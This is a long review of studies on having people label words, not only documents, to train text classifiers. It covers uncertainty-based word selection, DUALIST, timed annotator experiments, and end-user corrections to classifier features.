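Unlike a fixed list of candidates, the list in the system of Raghavan and colleagues is updated every round to reflect what the model has learned. The system computes information gain from the documents labeled so far and the five unlabeled documents that it places most confidently in the class. It then shows the annotator the top ten features not yet marked as relevant. Useful words tend to appear early. In the cars and motorcycles problem, "car" appeared in the first round 70% of the time and "bike" within five rounds 80% of the time. In a simulation of the Hurricane Mitch problem that replayed people's recorded judgments, ten rounds of questions about words gave nearly all the benefit.

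In 2009, Druck and colleagues looked for the words whose labels would most reduce the model's uncertainty. The exact calculation would require retraining the model for every possible answer to every possible question, so they used approximations. Their two tasks were to divide up 300 apartment advertisements, as in the earlier GE work, and 500 bibliographic references, which have 13 fields such as author and book title. At each place where a word occurs, the model assigns a probability to each field. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, is zero when the model is certain and largest when all the fields are equally likely. If a word occurs C times,

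total uncertainty = the sum of the entropies at its C occurrences

weighted uncertainty = ln(C) × the average entropy

diverse uncertainty = total uncertainty × the average dissimilarity to the words already labeled

Two words are similar here if the same words tend to occur within three places of them. Suppose one word occurs 1,000 times with an average entropy of 0.3, a second 50 times with 0.9, and a third twice with 1.5. Total uncertainty is highest for the first word (300, against 45 for the second and 3 for the third). The plain average is highest for the third, which is too rare to matter. Weighted uncertainty is highest for the second (3.5, against 2.1 for the first and 1.0 for the third).

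The oracle in these experiments labeled a word only if the entropy of the word's fields was at most 0.7, and skipped it otherwise. With natural logarithms, this threshold is just high enough to include a word split evenly between two fields. Each run simulated ten minutes of annotation. Based on preliminary observations of users, the simulation assumed that labeling a word took 4 seconds, skipping one took 2 seconds, and labeling one word of running text in an advertisement or reference took 0.7 seconds. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

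| What the annotator labels | Apartment ads | References |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 53.6 | 81.1 |
| Sequences chosen by uncertainty sampling | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Random words | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| Most frequent words | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Words from a topic model | 71.4 | 85.0 |
| Words similar to a labeled word | 65.9 | 79.2 |
| Words dissimilar to the labeled words | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 73.6 | 88.2 |
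| Weighted uncertainty | 74.6 | 88.1 |
| Diverse uncertainty | 74.4 | 87.5 |

On the references, switching from well-chosen sequences to random words gained only half a point, and choosing the words by weighted uncertainty gained another 4.4. On the advertisements, the same two steps gained about 7 and 10 points. If anything, the comparison favors the sequences, because Druck and colleagues tuned one setting of the sequence method on the test data. The advertisements are also long, so at 0.7 seconds per word, ten minutes is enough to label about seven. A model trained on 22 random advertisements, which would take half an hour to label, reached 66.1%.

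The three uncertainty measures ended with similar results, so the exact formula seems to matter little. On the references, the model learned faster with weighted uncertainty, averaging 80.3% accuracy over the ten minutes, against 76.9% with total uncertainty. Druck and colleagues found that the uncertainty measures tended to pick frequent words in the early rounds and that the oracle skipped many of these.

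### Uncertain words and uninformative words

*Uncertainty Sampling and Transductive Experimental Design for Active Dual Supervision*, by Sindhwani, Melville and Lawrence (2009), seems to show the opposite. Asking about the words the model was least certain of worked much worse than asking about those it was most certain of, and often worse than asking about random words.

Active dual supervision is active learning in which the program can ask for labels on both documents and words. Sindhwani and colleagues' model links each document to its words in a network. Labels spread along the links, giving every word and document a score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The oracle could label the 100 words with the highest information gain in a vocabulary of 1,500, and it answered "don't know" for the rest. On documents about baseball and hockey, the program found 58% of these 100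 words in 200 questions when it asked about the words with the most extreme scores, 13.5% when it asked at random, and 1.2% when it asked about words with scores near zero.

A score near zero can mean that the model has too little information about a word, but more often the word has nothing to do with either class. In 2009, Druck and colleagues instead measured the uncertainty about the label at each place where a word occurs. Suppose "address" occurs 100 times in the apartment advertisements, and the model assigns 50 of these to the address field and 50 to the contact field, all with certainty. The uncertainty of the word as a whole is high because its labels are evenly split, but the total over its 100 occurrences is zero, so there is no need to query it. Druck and colleagues argue that the poor results of Sindhwani and colleagues probably come from measuring the uncertainty of the word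 as a whole. They tested such a measure, but all four published accuracy figures for it are identical to those for choosing the most frequent words. One row is probably a copy of the other, so the experiment can't show whether their explanation is right.

Asking about words with extreme scores often only confirms what the model already predicts. Sindhwani and colleagues also tried choosing the words that would most reduce the variance of the predictions over all the documents. On baseball and hockey, this method found only 28% of the useful words, but the words it found appeared to be better, and it was surprisingly effective on the newsgroup data. On film reviews it did worse than random choice. The calculation ignores the labels, so it picked topical words like "action" and "drama", which fit good and bad reviews equally well.

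### Choosing between a word and a document

Scores for words and documents are on different scales, so a program can't choose between them by taking the higher score. Sindhwani and colleagues had the program choose at random. With a fixed probability it queried a document whose predicted label was uncertain, and otherwise a word whose predicted label was certain. They set the cost of a question at 1 unit for a document and 0.2 for a word. For baseball and hockey, 200 questions about documents cost 200 units, while a mixture with 60% documents gave the same accuracy for about 130. The best mixture varied, with accuracy peaking at 80% documents for film reviews. For medicine and space, asking only about words gave the highest accuracy at the lowest cost.

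Nobody knows the best mixture for a new problem in advance. Attenberg, Melville and colleagues, in *Selective Data Acquisition for Machine Learning*, describe a way to compare the two kinds of question directly, by estimating how much each would improve the classifier per unit of cost:

expected utility = Σ P(answer) × U(answer) / cost

U(answer) is the improvement that would follow from that answer. Suppose the program estimates a 60% chance that the annotator will label "puck" with hockey, which would raise accuracy by 2 points, a 10% chance of a baseball label, which would raise it by 1 point, and a 30% chance of "don't know". At a cost of 0.2, the expected utility is 1.3/0.2 = 6.5. A document with a cost of 1 that would raise accuracy by 3 points, whatever its label, has an expected utility of 3. The program should ask about "puck", even though labeling the document would raise accuracy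 more.

This method takes a lot of computation. With 1,500 candidate words and two useful answers for each, the program would have to retrain 3,000 times before every question, which takes five minutes even at a tenth of a second each. It can reduce this time by considering only a sample of the candidates. The estimates of U are also unreliable. They usually come from the labeled documents, which are few at first and unrepresentative because the program chose them. Attenberg and colleagues warn that the estimates can be arbitrarily inaccurate in the worst case.

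Settles's program DUALIST avoids the comparison by letting the annotator decide. It ranks words by information gain, calculated from the annotator's labels and its own predictions for the unlabeled documents. Each word appears under the class in which it occurs most often, and under any other class in which it occurs at least 75% as often.

### Two results for baseball and hockey

The case for labeled words depends heavily on GE, and the published results for GE conflict. In 2008, Druck and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.954 on the problem of separating baseball from hockey. In 2011, Settles compared GE with naive Bayes and reported an accuracy of 49.9% for GE on the same problem. The two experiments differ in several ways.

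| | Druck and colleagues (2008) | Settles (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled words | 50, or 10.8 on average from the topic model | 20 |
| Word gets a second class if it occurs there | at least half as often | at least 75% as often |
| Training data | 75% of posts, ten random splits | 90% of posts, ten folds |
| Measure | F1, averaged over classes | accuracy |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.954, or 0.915 | 49.9% |
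| IBM or Mac | 0.855, or 0.817 | 50.5% |
| University web pages | 0.774, or 0.615 | 22.2% |

None of these differences explains the gap. The two sports groups are about the same size, so an F1 of 0.954 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 95%. The number of words can't be the reason either, because Settles supplied 20 and GE reached 0.915 with about 11. The words themselves were good enough, since naive Bayes did well with the same ones. Sindhwani and colleagues did not rerun GE, but they repeated the 2008 setup with their own network model and got F1 scores between 0.905 and 0.959, which confirms that a few words are enough for this problem.

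An accuracy of 49.9% is about what a classifier gets by putting every post in the same class. Because GE's objective is not convex, training may have stopped at a poor solution, though a fault in the software or its settings could produce the same result. The software worked on at least some tasks, since GE reached 90.8% on cars against motorcycles in the same set of experiments. On the full 20 Newsgroups collection, Settles got 49.7% with ten words per class, close to the 51% that Druck and colleagues had reported for a list of 138 words written by hand for an earlier study.

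The 2008 figures probably show what GE achieves when training works, and the 2011 figures probably show that it can fail without warning. Settles concluded that naive Bayes is more accurate than GE with 5 to 20 words per class. The size of that advantage is uncertain because GE appears to have failed in some of the comparisons. But naive Bayes was also more accurate where GE had clearly learned something, by 97.6% to 90.8% on cars and motorcycles and by 92.8% to 86.9% on four science newsgroups.

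### When more labeled words do harm

More labeled words made DUALIST more accurate, except on the Reuters articles. Settles points to earlier studies of the same collection, which found that a few keywords chosen by experts could outperform learned classifiers and that keeping only three or four features per class helped a great deal.

The results of Raghavan and colleagues seem to contradict this. With seven labeled documents, the best feature sets for their ten Reuters topics contained 8,481 features on average. But their program only kept those features available and used the labeled documents to decide how much weight each one received, so including a weak word did little harm. DUALIST counts a weak labeled word as much as a strong one, so labeling weak words can do a lot of harm.

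Settles expected people to stop labeling words once they ran out of ones they felt sure of, and to turn to documents instead.

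## Timed experiments with human annotators

To find out whether labeling words saves time, researchers have to time people as they work. Most who did so recruited between three and eight annotators. The main exception is *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers* (2012), for which Settles and Zhu hired annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the results of 171.

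| Study | People | Seconds per word | Seconds per document | Quality of the chosen words | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavan and colleagues, 2006 | 8 | 2.8 | 14.3 | precision 0.58, recall 0.65 | higher F1 on five of five topics with seven documents |
| Druck and colleagues, 2008 | 3 | 3.7 times faster than documents | – | precision 0.62, recall 0.96 | similar final accuracy, reached much sooner |
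| Druck and colleagues, 2009 | 3 | 4 to label, 2 to skip | 0.7 per word of text | not measured | better for three of three people |
| Settles, 2011 | 5 | 3.2 | 10.8 | not measured | better in 13 of 15 trials |
| Settles and Zhu, 2012 | 171 | not reported | not reported | not measured | better on one of two collections |
| Poulis and Dasgupta, 2017 | 5 | not timed | not timed | better than unchosen words in four of five classes | not tested |

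The times in the third row are the estimates used in the 2009 simulations. At those rates, labeling an average apartment advertisement takes as long as labeling 20 words.

### Judging words one at a time

Raghavan and colleagues recruited six graduate students, five of them in computer science, and two employees of an information technology company. Five of the eight understood document classification, but none had worked with these collections. A non-expert could follow all five problems: baseball versus hockey, cars versus motorcycles, company earnings, Middle East politics and Hurricane Mitch. Each participant worked on two or three of them.

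For each problem, the researchers took the 20 words or phrases with the highest information gain and mixed in others from much further down the ranking. Participants saw them one at a time, without context, and marked each as relevant or as "not relevant/don't know". They were not allowed to look anything up. They labeled 15 documents per problem afterwards, so that reading the documents could not help them judge the words or phrases.

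Participants took about five times as long to judge a document as a word, with a ratio between 4.4 and 5.6 on all five problems. Longer documents took only slightly longer (the correlation between length and time was 0.29), perhaps because the instructions told participants to read only as much as they needed. Although words were quicker to judge, participants rated them 3.8 on a five-point scale of ease, compared with 4.2 for documents. Those who knew little about a subject generally found its words very hard to judge.

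A precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.65 mean that a typical participant marked about 22 words as relevant, including 13 of the oracle's 20. An active learner that had seen 50 labeled documents, which would take a person 12 minutes to label, had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.38. This comparison probably favors the participants, because they chose from a list that contained all 20 words, whereas the learner presumably had to find them in the whole vocabulary. On Hurricane Mitch, the learner had higher recall than the participants (0.65 against 0.56).

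To measure how far participants agreed with each other, Raghavan and colleagues used the kappa statistic, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 40 of 100 words as relevant. If they did so at random, they would agree on about 52 words, 16 that both marked and 36 that neither marked. If they actually agree on 85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69. The average in the study was 0.68, which counts as substantial agreement on a widely used scale. Kappa was highest for Hurricane Mitch (0.86) and lowest for earnings and for baseball against hockey (both 0.50).

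Participants varied considerably in how many words they marked, which Raghavan and colleagues attributed to differences in caution. Missing context caused errors; for example, one participant did not recognize "ct" as "cents" and suggested showing words in context. In normal use, annotators alternate between judging words and documents, so they could correct such a mistake.

Someone who labels documents badly can still be good at judging words. One participant without a background in finance often confused articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions, but missed only six of the 20 relevant words and wrongly marked five others as relevant. Judging words was easier in one respect, because participants did not have to say which class a word indicated.

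### Replaying the judgments

Raghavan and colleagues recorded which words each participant marked and replayed the answers in a simulation, instead of having participants train a classifier directly. This let them repeat the simulation with different starting documents. After each labeled document, the program proposed ten words, and the simulation treated a word as relevant if the participant had marked it. It treated words the participant had never seen as unmarked, so it may understate what a live annotator would contribute. The table gives F1 with and without these judgments.

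| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and participants' words | 7 documents and oracle's words | 22 documents | 22 documents and participants' words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

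With seven documents, the participants' words produced at least two-thirds as much improvement as the oracle's words on every topic. The gap was sometimes larger with more documents. For cars and motorcycles with 22 documents, the participants' words added 0.02 and the oracle's added 0.12. The words of the participant who confused earnings with acquisitions also raised the classifier's learning efficiency, from 0.10 to 0.29.

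These comparisons hold the number of documents constant, but judging words takes time too. By the seventh document, the program has asked about up to 50 words, which takes 141 seconds at 2.8 seconds each. In that time, the annotator could have labeled ten more documents. A fair comparison is therefore between seven documents with words and about 17 documents without them. Raghavan and colleagues do not give F1 for 17 documents, but on four of the five topics, the scores for 7 and 22 documents suggest that F1 would be close to the score with words. Labeling words is clearly better only on Hurricane Mitch, where the classifier's F1 is just 0.08 even after 22 documents without words.

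This estimate is rough. Showing words as a list would probably take less time, as Raghavan and colleagues expected, and this would favor words. But the baselines in the table may be too low. Elsewhere in the article, what appears to be the same method scores 0.59 on baseball against hockey and 0.43 on cars against motorcycles with seven documents.

The simulation also covered ten news events, for which the relevant words came from official topic descriptions instead of participants. Using these words raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.24 with seven documents and from 0.18 to 0.22 with 22, but lowered average efficiency from 0.14 to 0.11. Efficiency covers the whole period up to 42 documents, so the words may have made the classifier perform worse at other points. No participant judged these words, so the fall in efficiency is not evidence about people's judgments.

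Raghavan and Allan ran another preliminary user study in 2007. Annotators judged whether a word was more likely to appear in relevant or irrelevant documents. Their choices overlapped with the oracle's by more than 60%, and the resulting classifier performed about as well as one trained with the oracle.

### Mistakes or a strict oracle

In 2008, Druck and colleagues timed three people on three pairs of newsgroups: IBM against Mac computers, medicine against space, and baseball against hockey. For each pair, every participant went through 100 words from a topic model and then 100 documents, and could discard any item that seemed ambiguous. The researchers chose the documents by uncertainty sampling but kept the word list fixed. They put the words first to give document labeling the greatest benefit, since participants would know the task better by then.

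They trained one classifier on the labeled words with GE and another on the labeled documents with entropy regularization. After all 100 words and all 100 documents, the GE classifier was only 1 percentage point more accurate on average, but it became accurate much sooner. One participant's classifier for IBM against Mac was more accurate after 30 seconds of labeling words than after 12 minutes of labeling documents. Another participant's classifier for baseball against hockey reached 90% accuracy after 90 seconds of labeling words, whereas 90 seconds of labeling documents gave about 50%, no better than guessing. These are the most striking of the nine comparisons, but labeling words also gave better accuracy for the same time in most of the others.

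Participants were careful with documents, and 95% of their labels were correct. However, they discarded about a quarter of the documents, and one person labeled only about 40 of the 100 on IBM and Mac computers. They were less selective with words. They found 96% of the words that the oracle accepted, but the oracle rejected 38% of the words they labeled.

At least some of the extra labels that lowered precision to 0.62 were reasonable, which makes the figure less worrying. For baseball against hockey, where precision was lowest, all three participants had 16 labeled words in common, such as "braves" and "nhl". Together with the published precision and recall, this overlap implies that the oracle accepted 13 of the 100 candidates and that the participants labeled 23, 32 and 24. Two participants labeled all 13 of the oracle's words and the third labeled 12, so the oracle must have rejected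 four of the 16 shared words. All 16 are reasonable signs of their sport, so those four are not mistakes.

The oracle's threshold was deliberately strict and excluded many sensible but less common words. Druck and colleagues judged the extra words that people had labeled to be moderately relevant.

Some of the labels were probably real mistakes. Apart from the 16 shared words and any others that the oracle accepted, two participants labeled seven more words each, and the third labeled 15. The third participant also had the lowest precision on all three tasks, which Druck and colleagues suspected was due to unfamiliarity with the subjects. They suggested letting annotators look through the data before they start.

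Labeling words saved less time than the speed of each judgment suggests, because the participants discarded most of the words. On average, they kept 26 of the 100 words about baseball and hockey, but about 82 of the 100 documents. If judging a document took 3.7 times as long as judging a word, even for discarded items, then each labeled word took as long as about 3.8 word judgments, and each labeled document as long as about 4.5. Most of the advantage on this task must therefore have come from how much the classifier learned from each labeled word.

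Poulis and Dasgupta measured the quality of the words annotators chose without using an oracle's threshold. Their five annotators labeled 50 random posts from five newsgroups and picked predictive words for each post, from a list or by entering a word from the post. For every word, the researchers calculated what share of the documents containing it belonged to the class in question. The table gives the averages.

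| Newsgroup | Words that annotators picked | Words they did not pick |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East politics | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Medicine | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Cars | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Computer graphics | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Items for sale | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The words picked for the Middle East were almost perfect signs of the class. The words for the for-sale group were the exception, because some annotators confused that group with cars or computer graphics. A word that people associate with cars is a poor sign of a for-sale notice, even if it occurs in one. An error about a document carried over to every word picked from it. This did not happen in the earnings example, where the participant judged words separately from documents, so confusion about the documents did little harm to the word judgments.

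The averages do not account for how often a word occurs. A word found only in one medical post has a perfect score of 1 for medicine but contributes almost nothing to a classifier. Such words may explain why the words people did not pick score so high. The experiment therefore shows that people mostly avoid misleading words, but not how much their choices would improve a classifier.

### Screens that show many words at once

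A person can read a list of words at a glance, but not a stack of documents. In 2009, Druck and colleagues tested whether a better interface could make use of this. Their serial interface showed one word at a time, with several examples of it in context and the model's current predictions for its labels. Their grid interface showed many words in groups of five. The words in a group tended to occur in similar contexts, so an annotator could often give them all the same label. Selecting a word showed the same examples and predictions as the serial interface.

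Three people each spent ten minutes with each interface for labeling words and ten minutes labeling whole texts. The interface for whole texts was also efficient, since users could select a segment and label it with one keystroke. One person labeled apartment advertisements and the other two labeled bibliographic references. All three trained a better model by labeling words than by labeling texts. The grid was slightly worse than the serial interface for the first person, who had found the definitions of the fields imprecise. The grid gave higher average accuracy for the second person and worked especially well for the third. Because only one person labeled advertisements, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the interface from the effects of the person and the task.

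These people were less accurate than the simulated annotator. Their accuracy stayed below 65% on the advertisements and below 70% and 85% on the references. The simulated annotator reached 74.6% and 88.1% in runs of the same length that chose words in the same way, although it had the advantage of starting with ten labeled words.

Annotators also had to wait while the model retrained after every two minutes of labeling, so ten minutes of work on the references took more than half an hour. Druck and colleagues point out that labeling words was still better when they counted the total time, and that people can do something else while they wait.

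Settles designed DUALIST to avoid such delays. Its screen shows documents on the left and words on the right, with one column of words for each class. A user thinking about baseball can go down the baseball column and click "plate", "pitcher" and "bases". Users can also add their own words in a box at the top of each column, and they can remove a label at any time. The program retrains only when the user presses a button. It could retrain after every click, but users found this frustrating because words moved or disappeared just as they were about to label them.

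Five members of Settles's research group tested the program on university web pages, science newsgroups and film reviews. They spent six minutes on each collection in each of three conditions: labeling words and documents, labeling documents chosen by uncertainty sampling, and labeling random documents. There were 15 trials with words, one for each person and collection. The annotators had a minute or two to get used to the program and could not see how accurate their classifier was.

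In 13 of the 15 trials, the classifier learned significantly better with words than without them. It often got within 90% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the labels. In the other two trials, it did about as well as with documents alone.

In one of these two, a participant labeled only four words for the film reviews, typing in all four and never responding to the program's suggestions, so the classifier had very little to learn from. In the other, a participant labeling web pages relied entirely on the suggestions and found the words for course pages easier than those for the other three classes. As a result, 71% of this participant's word labels were for courses, including doubtful ones such as "instructor", which also fits faculty pages. The classifier then assigned too many pages to the course class.

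Labeling a word took 3.2 seconds on average, typing in a new one took 5.9, and removing a label took 1.8. Labeling a document took 10.8 seconds, and deciding to ignore one took 9.9. Labeling a document thus took 3.4 times as long as labeling a word, less than the five-to-one ratio in the 2006 study. However, DUALIST's users could skip unhelpful words in a list without rejecting them one by one, so each 3.2 seconds produced a usable label.

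Participants spent most of the first three minutes on words and then turned increasingly to documents, as Settles had expected. However, a six-minute session is too short to show whether people would return to words later, once the program had found new ones to suggest.

Labeling words may also have made people faster with documents. When they could label both words and documents, they took 9.7 seconds to label a document and 7.5 to ignore one. With random documents and no words, they took 12.3 and 15.4 seconds. They ignored more documents when words were available (7.7 per trial, against 2.5 with random documents), which makes sense because the program was choosing posts that were ambiguous to the model. They made about one labeling error per trial when the program chose the documents and 1.6 when the documents were random.

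Settles also had people use DUALIST on tasks other than sorting documents by topic. In ten minutes, an annotator built a filter for English-language Twitter posts that was right about 85% of the time. Another 20 minutes produced a classifier of positive, negative and neutral posts with an accuracy of about 66%; human judges agreed with each other 77% of the time on this task. Annotators also spent ten minutes per word building classifiers that decide which sense of a word such as "hard" a sentence uses. These were 78% to 83% accurate, using an average of 76 labeled sentences and 32 labeled words or phrases. The trials show that the program is usable for a range of problems, but not that labeling words helped, because nobody did the same tasks by labeling documents alone.

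### From colleagues to strangers

Members of a language and machine learning research group may already know which words a classifier can use. Settles and Zhu therefore repeated the experiment with people from Mechanical Turk, who read a short tutorial before starting. Each person worked in only one condition, for six minutes on the science newsgroups or ten minutes on the film reviews. Settles and Zhu offered a bonus for the best classifier to encourage careful work. They excluded people who had technical problems and four who appeared to be clicking at random.

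On the science newsgroups, people who could label words had significantly more accurate classifiers after about four minutes and were still ahead at the end. On film reviews, the conditions did not differ significantly, and for much of the session people who could label words seemed to be slightly behind those who labeled documents chosen by the program.

Average accuracy stayed below 70% on the science newsgroups and below 64% on the film reviews. In Settles's simulations, ten oracle-chosen words per class and no documents had given 92.8% and 72.0%. Annotators working at the speed of his colleagues could label 40 words in six minutes, so the difference probably has more to do with which words people labeled than with how many.

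Some annotators with the full program did much better than others. Settles and Zhu grouped them by how many words they had typed in themselves. On film reviews, eight of the 32 people added 21 to 62 words, 13 added one to 15, and 11 added none. The eight who added the most had the best classifiers and also did better than the average person who labeled only documents. On the science newsgroups, five of 23 added at least 24 words, and nine added none. So roughly a quarter of the annotators could supply more than 20 words, unlike the unaided users of Liu and colleagues, perhaps because the lists on the screen gave them ideas.

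Settles and Zhu then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of action contributed to the final accuracy. On film reviews, each added word was associated with a 0.2 percentage point increase in accuracy. Labeling words that the program had suggested had almost no measurable effect on either collection. On the science newsgroups, the clearest factor was how evenly people spread their labels over the four classes, though the evidence was weak. The findings on added words and even labeling match the failures of two of Settles's colleagues, one of whom labeled too few words and the other too many for a single class.

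This does not prove that asking people to add more words would improve their classifiers. People who think of many words for good and bad films may know more about films or take more care, and the regressions explain less than half of the variation in accuracy. Testing this would require randomly assigning people either to add words or only to answer the program's questions.

The results from the 171 annotators also show how far the smaller studies can mislead. Four of Settles's five colleagues clearly did better with words on the film reviews, but among strangers the average advantage on the same collection disappeared. Das, Moore and Wong similarly criticized the 2006 study for not evaluating feature labeling statistically with many actual end users. Experiments with three people, like those of 2008 and 2009, can show that a method is workable but provide little evidence of how well a typical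 person would do.

The choice of tasks also favors word labeling. Most of the experiments used topics with a distinctive vocabulary, such as hockey, medicine or a named hurricane. Film reviews have no word that indicates the reviewer's opinion as clearly as "puck" indicates hockey, since even "funny" may describe a successful comedy or a joke that should have been funny. They were the only collection without a distinctive vocabulary on which anyone compared timed groups of annotators, and the results were the least favorable to word labeling.

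The document-based methods in these comparisons were also weak by present standards. They had to learn the meaning of every word from the labeled documents, with at most some help from unlabeled ones, and after 90 seconds of labeling could still do no better than chance at telling baseball from hockey. A current language model already associates "puck" with hockey before any labeling. The measured times for reading a word or a document should still hold, but the gains in accuracy from labeling features would probably be much smaller with such a model as the starting point.

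## What happens when ordinary users correct a system's features

The annotators in the timed experiments were training classifiers for researchers. Users of an email program or a news recommender instead start with its existing predictions and want to fix the wrong ones. If the program shows which words led to a prediction, users can change those words directly. In studies, the effects of such corrections have ranged from clear gains to clear harm, sometimes with the same set of suggestions.

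### What people ask a program to change

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, gave 13 students printed emails that had belonged to an employee of the energy company Enron. None of the students had a computer science background. Two learning programs had sorted the emails into folders called Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each printout explained the program's choice with a rule, a list of words or a similar email from the training set. The students thought aloud and wrote corrections on the paper in any form they liked. (The group had first described this part of the work in 2007, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*.)

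Of the students' 331 suggestions, 53% were to add or remove a word and 12% were to change a word's importance. Most of the others involved things that a list of word counts cannot express. One student wanted the program to recognize web addresses, and another wanted it to give weight to a message because it came from the company's chairman. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that a little over half of the suggestions could be built into the two programs.

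Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand. The word lists caused trouble because they included words that counted against the chosen folder, and nobody said anything positive about those words. The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the program's choice of folder 28% of the time, and in about a fifth of these cases the program had chosen the same folder as the emails' original owner.

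### One set of suggestions, two results

Stumpf and colleagues then tested whether the suggested words would improve a naive Bayes classifier that separated Personal from Enron News emails. They trained it on 50 emails and up to 11 more that the students had checked, and tested it on 371.

The first method turned the suggestions into constraints. It deleted any word a student had rejected or marked down. A word a student had added or marked up had to count in favor of its folder and predict that folder better than the ten best words the student had not chosen.

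The second method, user co-training, treated the student's words as a separate classifier. For each unlabeled email and each folder, the program counted how many of the student's words for that folder appeared in the email and multiplied the count by the naive Bayes model's confidence that the email belonged there. It then added the ten emails with the clearest results to the training set, so the student's words influenced the model only through those emails.

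When the students worked from word lists, the classifier's accuracy averaged 64% with their folder corrections alone, 59% with the constraints and 77% with user co-training. The constraints raised accuracy from 44% to 79% for one student and lowered it from 65% to 30% for another. Some students named words that the model already relied on, such as "enron" for Enron News. Others named too few words to matter, and some of the constraints forced the model into poor settings.

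The rise to 77% was statistically significant, but a program that filed every email under Personal would have scored 76%, because 283 of the 371 test emails were personal. User co-training improved some very poor classifiers, but the accuracy figures are not evidence that it produced good ones. With suggestions based on similar emails instead of word lists, user co-training averaged only 68% accuracy, and the improvement was not significant.

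### How a successful correction can do harm

One student asked whether the computer could tell "resumé" from "resume", since an email might contain "resume" without being about a job. An invented example shows how a user might make the classifier worse by trying to fix this problem.

Suppose a program adds up word weights to decide whether an email belongs in the Resumé folder. "Resume" has a weight of 1.5, "interview" 1.2 and "deliveries" −0.2, and the constant is −1. "Gas deliveries resume Monday" scores 1.5 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.3, so the program wrongly files it as a job application. The user deletes "resume" from the model, the score falls to −1.2, and the email leaves the folder.

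The mailbox also contains 70 job applications with the word "resume". Of these, 45 mention an interview, so their score falls from 1.7 to 0.2 and they stay in the folder. The other 25 contain little more than "my resume is attached". Their score falls from 0.5 to −1, and the program now misfiles them. If the deletion fixes ten emails like the one about gas deliveries, errors rise from 10 to 25, even though the email on the screen is now in the right place.

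A smaller change would have worked. With a weight of 1.1 for "resume", the email about gas deliveries scores −0.1 and the short applications score 0.1, so all are filed correctly. The user could also have made "deliveries" count more strongly against the folder. But a user looking at one email can't know how much they can change a weight before other emails are misfiled.

The program can list the 35 emails whose predictions changed, but it can identify the 10 improvements and 25 new errors only if someone has labeled those emails. None of the studies discussed here counted how many predictions each edit fixed and broke, so they do not show how common this problem is.

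### Words highlighted without seeing the result

For *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues recruited 43 people and excluded anyone who studied computer science or had a background in machine learning. Each participant read 24 newsgroup posts, already correctly labeled as computers, things for sale, medicine or space. They had 12 minutes to highlight anything that would help a computer label future posts. They saw no predictions, and the researchers trained the classifiers afterwards.

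Participants highlighted 32 features on average, or eight per topic. About 40% of these were new to the classifier, including phrases ("space shuttle"), word pairs ("cold" with "flu"), and punctuation (a dollar sign). Adding them to the vocabulary improved the results slightly.

Participants and the oracle often chose different words. The oracle's top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant picked. The word probably comes from the lines that introduce quoted messages, so it may be a quirk of this collection. The participants' features had lower average information gain than the oracle's (0.035 against 0.078), but they were closer in meaning to their topics according to a database of commonsense knowledge.

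Das and colleagues also developed a method that uses such highlights as hints. Locally weighted logistic regression trains a separate classifier for every new post and gives the most influence to labeled posts that resemble it. The highlighted words change how close a labeled post appears to be:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) × (1 − (a − b/(M − 1)))

Here a is the sum of the new post's values for words that the user tied to the labeled post's class, b is the sum for words tied to other classes, and M is the number of classes. Suppose there are four classes, and a new post's values sum to 0.6 for space words and 0.3 for medicine words. A labeled space post and a labeled medicine post each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the new post. The space post's distance is 0.9 × (1 − (0.6 − 0.1)) = 0.45, and the medicine post's is 0.9 × (1 − (0.3 − 0.2)) = 0.81. The space post therefore has more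 influence, but the user has not fixed any word's weight.

This method did significantly better with the participants' features than without them, as did the naive Bayes method from DUALIST and a support vector machine that combined rescaling with one-word documents. Naive Bayes did best. F1 scores were lower than with the oracle's words, in some cases by about 0.1.

The results were less consistent when the methods also learned from unlabeled posts. A version of the local method improved further and did best. Naive Bayes did slightly worse than without them, and a support vector machine with soft labels did worse than one that used no highlights. Generalized expectation training came last, although it had reached an F1 of 0.82 on the same newsgroups with ten oracle words per class. Das and colleagues attribute this to the method relying only on the participants' words for supervision. Training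 on unlabeled posts can also spread a mistaken word label to many other words, which may explain some of the losses.

### Editing a classifier while it changes

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues let people edit a classifier and see the effects immediately. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email reader and uses naive Bayes to sort messages about hockey and baseball. It shows which words led to each prediction and their relative importance. A chart shows every word in the model, each with one bar per sport. Users can add or delete words and drag the bars up or down.

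Several parts of the program should make harmful edits less likely. When a user types a word, the program shows how many messages contain it. After each change, arrows mark the predictions that became more or less confident, and a gray background marks those that switched folders. The user can undo any number of steps.

Dragging a bar upward adds imagined occurrences of the word, as labeling a word does in DUALIST. Unlike DUALIST, EluciDebug keeps the ratio of imagined to real occurrences constant, so a word with 10 real and 20 imagined occurrences will have 100 imagined ones once it has 50 real ones. Kulesza and colleagues chose this design because people stop giving feedback if a system seems to ignore it. But further labels don't weaken a mistaken edit, so the user has to notice it and change it back.

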